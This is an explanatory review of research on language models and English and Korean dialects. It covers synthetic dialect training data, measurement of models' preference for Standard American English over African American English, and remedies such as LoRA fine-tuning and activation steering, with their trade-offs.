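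Some results suggest that this happened. After training on all the examples, Qwen3 8B correctly named the variety in 99.9% of eight-turn dialogues with dialect grammar, which would be implausible for real speech in varieties as close as Irish and Scottish English. A copy trained only on the version with restrained grammar scored 92.6% on that version but 48.2% on the version with users' grammar. Changing the program's settings alone roughly halved its accuracy, though it remained above the original model's 25.6%.

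Oh and colleagues trained a Qwen3 8B model on 15% of the examples and also tested it on real text from the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from many countries. The training raised its accuracy in naming the variety from 38.9% to 58.3%. On the generated dialogues, it raised accuracy from about 33% to 91%, a gain three times as large.

The improvement on real text is still substantial and appeared in five of the six varieties tested. Irish English was the exception, partly because the model tended to label any conversation containing "wee" as Scottish. The test was easier than everyday use would be, because the researchers removed text without dialect markers. The American samples were also personal letters, while the others were transcribed conversations, so a model could have recognised American English by register rather than dialect.

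A model trained only to identify the variety got 10.6 points worse on average at choosing the right reply, but training on replies improved identification. Neither test measures whether an Irish or Nigerian user gets better answers to questions, and Oh and colleagues report no test of general ability after fine-tuning.

### How much of the gain generated text can supply

A Korean study compared generated and real dialect text directly. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, trained copies of a Qwen model with 27 billion weights on five regional dialects. One copy learned from 8,600 real examples. Another learned from 26,600 examples that a program had made by replacing standard words and endings with dialect ones. Han then calculated how much of the gain from real text the generated text had recovered:

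recovery = (score with generated text − original score) / (score with real text − original score)

| Task | Original model | Generated text | Real text | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning dialect into standard Korean | 50.7 | 69.5 | 80.1 | 64% |
| Naming the region | 24.7 | 74.6 | 79.4 | 91% |
| Turning standard Korean into dialect | 45.2 | 59.0 | 64.2 | 72% |

Naming the region is scored as the percentage of correct answers. The other two scores measure how many short sequences of letters a model's answer shares with a person's version. All three tests used real Korean sentences, so they do not favour the generator. Generated text did best on naming the region, the skill that also carried over to real text in Oh and colleagues' trial. But in understanding, generated examples produced less than two thirds of the gain from real ones, even with three times as many.

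Han had also scored the models' dialect writing by counting words from a list of known regional forms. On one version of this score, generated text recovered 119% of the gain, so it seemed better than real text. Han then found that the generator could produce every form on the list, so a model could score well by repeating forms it had learned from the generated text.

To measure the effect, Han withheld a fifth of the forms from the generator, trained a new model on its output and scored only the withheld forms. Recovery fell from 91.8% to 8.1%, although the amount of training text was the same. Recovery on the three tasks in the table did not fall, so the new model understood dialect as well as before but had barely learned the withheld forms. The comparison had one main training run, although a second sample of generated text gave a similar result. No human judged the writing.

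The same limit would apply to slang, because text generated by a program cannot teach words that are missing from the program's list. Models might fill the gaps, though the slang they invent tends to be unlike people's. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports a related shortage in generated text more generally, finding that as a collection grows, the number of different words rises much faster in human writing than in machine writing.

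When altering text helps, imitating a dialect may not be the reason. In the trial by Srivastava and Chiang, fine-tuning on text that imitated differences in pronunciation gave slightly lower average scores on dialects than fine-tuning on unaltered standard text, and 1.6 points lower than fine-tuning on text with random letter changes.

Generated text seems to affect how a model writes. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of three models on about 20 million tokens from 18 national collections in the International Corpus of English. Afterwards the models still used almost no dialect features when they wrote. The features appeared only when the researchers fine-tuned the models on replies converted by rules into Australian, Indian or Northern British English.

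Two people familiar with each variety compared replies from the fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B with replies from an ordinary one. Leaving out ties, they judged the fine-tuned version more dialectal in 84% of the Indian pairs, 87% of the Northern British pairs and 48% of the Australian pairs. More dialectal replies were not always good. For example, one Northern British reply from another of the models included a reference to decisions that "align with me core values".

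Painter and colleagues also tried rewarding models for using as many listed dialect features as possible. The method that raised this count most produced the text that people judged least dialectal of the three compared. As in Han's study, a high score on a list of features did not mean the dialect was convincing.

### Real tweets and their SAE versions

For *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), the York researchers used real tweets as their main texts instead of generated dialect. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash translate the tweets into SAE, then back into AAE to check whether the meaning had survived. After dropping 16 failures, they had 17,479 sets, each with a tweet, its SAE version and the back-translation.

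For ReDial, the test of paired questions, AAE speakers instead rewrote SAE prompts in AAE. Starting from AAE text keeps features that a rewriter might leave out, but any awkwardness or tidying then ends up in the SAE version.

Three native speakers of AAE on the research team checked 2,000 of the sets. In 91.3% of cases, all three agreed on whether the SAE version kept the tweet's meaning. That figure measures their agreement, not the share of translations that were good. A program that scores similarity of meaning gave the tweets and their back-translations an average of 0.95 out of 1.

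The tweets come from the 2013 collection by Blodgett and colleagues, who relied on census data instead of asking users what dialect they spoke. Young people and African Americans were markedly over-represented on Twitter in its early years, according to *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017). The collection may therefore be closer to youth text than most corpora of AAE, but its slang is more than a decade old, and it mixes AAE grammar with the spelling habits of early Twitter.

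### Measuring the preference for SAE

The researchers split each tweet and its SAE version into an opening and an ending, then tested whether a model favours the ending that matches the opening. In their leading example, the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes" is followed by either "Imma stay in my room" (AAE) or "I'm going to stay in my room" (SAE). Asked which ending followed better, five of six models with 14 to 70 billion weights chose the SAE ending after the AAE opening, and all six chose it after the SAE opening.

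Multiple-choice answers are all or nothing, so the researchers also used the probabilities that the models gave to each ending. They calculated two scores for each pair:

SAE match = log P(SAE ending | SAE opening) − log P(AAE ending | SAE opening)

AAE match = log P(AAE ending | AAE opening) − log P(SAE ending | AAE opening)

A positive score means that the model favours the ending in the same variety as the opening. The preference score is the average difference:

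preference = average of (SAE match − AAE match)

The paper does not give probabilities for the dishes example, so these numbers are invented. Suppose that after the SAE opening, a model gives the SAE ending a log probability of −10 and the AAE ending −18, so the SAE match is 8. After the AAE opening, it gives the AAE ending −15 and the SAE ending −12, so the AAE match is −3. The preference is 8 − (−3), or 11. A model that favoured the matching ending equally strongly in both cases would score 0.

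The six models scored between 35 (Llama 3.1 70B) and 89 (Gemma 3 27B), so all leaned towards SAE. In every model, the preference for SAE was strongest on tweets with clause-level features of AAE, most of all negative concord, in which several negatives express one negation, as in "ain't nobody". Markers before the verb, such as "done" in "she done finished", came next. Habitual "be" and non-standard auxiliaries had smaller effects. Different features stood out in Pan and colleagues' tests, but those tests measured wrong answers, not preferences between endings.

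However, the score does not isolate dialect, because it adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in an ending, including any unusual spellings. One AAE ending in the paper contains "Upp" and "1 Minute it Would", while its SAE counterpart has ordinary spelling and punctuation. A model might favour the SAE endings partly because another language model wrote them in clean, predictable prose.

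Gemini also softened some tweets, turning a swear word into "nonsense", and chat models may favour polite wording. Lin and colleagues tested for a similar problem in ReDial by adding typos to the SAE prompts, but the York researchers made no such comparison. They could have used Gemini's back-translations, which are AAE text written by the same model, as a second set of endings.

The multiple-choice results depend more on where sentences are cut than the preference score does. For the main test, the researchers cut sentences where the meaning shifted most, and Phi-4 chose the AAE ending after 40.1% of AAE openings. When they cut the same sentences at the midpoint, it did so after 60.1%. They explain that a badly placed cut can leave missing or repeated words where an opening meets the ending from the other version, so models avoid mismatched endings for reasons unrelated to dialect. The preference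 score changed little, and they treat it as the main measure.

Sentiment labels also depended on the dialect. The researchers selected tweets whose original and back-translated versions got the same label (positive, negative or neutral) from a model. The SAE version got a different label in 13% to 48% of these cases, depending on the model. A company that sorts customers' posts by sentiment could therefore misread an AAE speaker's complaint, though the study doesn't show which label was right.

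### Comparing the remedies

The researchers tried five ways to reduce the preference:

- An instruction to treat AAE and SAE as equivalent and judge only by meaning.
- A prompt with four worked examples, each marking the ending that matched its opening.
- Context-aware decoding, which increases the influence of the preceding text on each prediction.
- LoRA fine-tuning on matching endings.
- Activation steering, the method that reduced abusive output in the trial with 4chan posts.

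For steering, the researchers ran 7,000 AAE–SAE pairs through each model and averaged the difference in internal state at each layer. This gives an arrow, v, that points from SAE towards AAE. They then disturbed the model's internal signals on AAE words and restored them one layer at a time, to find the four layers with the most influence on the preference. When the model runs, the program changes the state, h, of those layers at every token:

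new h = h + β × w × v

Here w is larger for more influential layers, and β sets the overall strength of the steering. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer can switch it off.

The table gives averages over the six models on 2,000 test pairs.

| Remedy | AAE ending chosen after AAE opening | SAE ending chosen after SAE opening | Preference score | Same sentiment for both versions |
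|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 84.1% | 63.6 | 69% |
| Instruction | 41.9% | 84.0% | 62.7 | 71% |
| Four examples | 45.3% | 85.0% | 58.9 | 73% |
| Context-aware decoding | 43.4% | 83.9% | 65.3 | 71% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 47.6% | 83.4% | 59.6 | 72% |
| Steering | 59.7% | 83.2% | 54.9 | 77% |

Steering raised the share of matching AAE endings by 21 points, compared with 9 for LoRA, the strongest alternative. Steering was the best method for every model on every measure of bias. But the preference score fell by only about 14%, and the models still chose the SAE ending after 40% of AAE openings.

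The instruction was a weak test of prompting because it told the models to ignore "dialect-specific wording". The two endings mean the same thing, so the models had no reason to choose the AAE one. In a separate check, asking for the "most stylistically consistent" ending helped some models and made others worse, so better wording alone may not be enough.

Three AAE speakers also compared the models' steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE openings, without knowing which were which. They judged the steered version a better match for the writer's dialect in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered version in 9.8%. They found exaggerated AAE in 35.2% of the unsteered texts and 5.1% of the steered ones. So the unsteered models sometimes caricatured AAE as well as turning it into SAE. GPT-4o-mini had similarly overused AAE features in the study by Sandoval and colleagues. The judges belonged to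 the research team, so a repeat with outside judges would be more convincing.

### What steering costs SAE users

At the strengths the researchers chose, steering raised perplexity on SAE endings by less than 5% in five models and by 19.4% in Phi-3, from 20.6 to 24.6. LoRA raised Phi-3's perplexity on SAE by 12%. At the highest steering strength they tried, Phi-4's perplexity on SAE rose from 26.5 to 45.2, and the share of the time it chose the matching SAE ending fell from 89% to 68%. A developer would therefore have to tune the strength for each model.

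Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics changed by at most 2.5 points. These tests had 500 and 200 questions, respectively, so they could have missed a small drop in scores.

A chatbot would also need to decide when to steer. The AAE speakers whom Sandoval and colleagues surveyed mostly wanted SAE or a choice between the two, and steering every conversation would push replies to SAE users towards AAE too. The steering study did not test a way to detect the user's variety or ask for a preference.

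### Was the fine-tuning strong enough?

The York researchers tested seven steering strengths and compared four ways to choose which layers to steer. For LoRA, they say only that they trained on matching endings from the 7,000 pairs. They don't give the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the size of the added matrices, and they don't report trying to find better settings.

The amount of text was also small. Tweets in 2013 could have at most 140 characters, and each ending is about half a tweet, so the 14,000 endings probably contain fewer than 200,000 words. Khan and colleagues used 30 million tokens for each of their Québec French runs. For three of the six models, the prompt with four examples raised the share of matching AAE endings about as much as LoRA did, which suggests that the fine-tuned models learned little from thousands of examples.

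LoRA can do more with a similar amount of real text. In the Korean study, training on 8,600 real examples raised Han's model from 24.7% to 79.4% on naming the region. The tasks differ, and Han trained the model on the same kinds of task as the test, but the gain makes the York result hard to attribute to LoRA or the number of examples. The York comparison is therefore evidence against one fine-tuning run, which was described in little detail, and not against adding dialect text in general.

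Steering still required dialect text. Finding the direction took the same 7,000 pairs as the fine-tuning, and choosing the layers took 1,200 more sentences. Steering improved the models' fit to AAE only slightly. Phi-4's perplexity on AAE endings fell from 123.9 to 107.4 with steering and to 113.0 with LoRA, while its perplexity on SAE endings was about 28 with either method. Steering mainly changes which of a model's existing patterns appear in its output, so it is unlikely to produce an expression the model has never learned.

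Heavier training has its own drawbacks. Painter and colleagues adjusted all of their models' weights during continued pretraining instead of using LoRA, then fine-tuned one set of models on ordinary instructions. The table compares scores on GLUE, a set of language tasks in SAE, with scores on a version converted to AAE using rules.

| Model | SAE, before | AAE, before | SAE, after | AAE, after | Gap before | Gap after |
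|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 68.4 | 56.1 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 12.3 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 | 43.2 | 49.3 | 43.8 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 | 52.8 | 50.8 | 43.7 | 10.0 | 7.1 |

The gap narrowed in all three models, although the added text covered national varieties of English and not AAE specifically. Only Qwen3 8B became clearly better at AAE. Llama 3.1 8B's AAE score barely changed, and its gap shrank because its SAE score fell. Gemma 3 4B lost 12 points on SAE and 9 on AAE, so its gap narrowed but it became worse for speakers of both varieties. Painter and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same amount of American text, so the changes may come more from the extra training than from the dialects in it.
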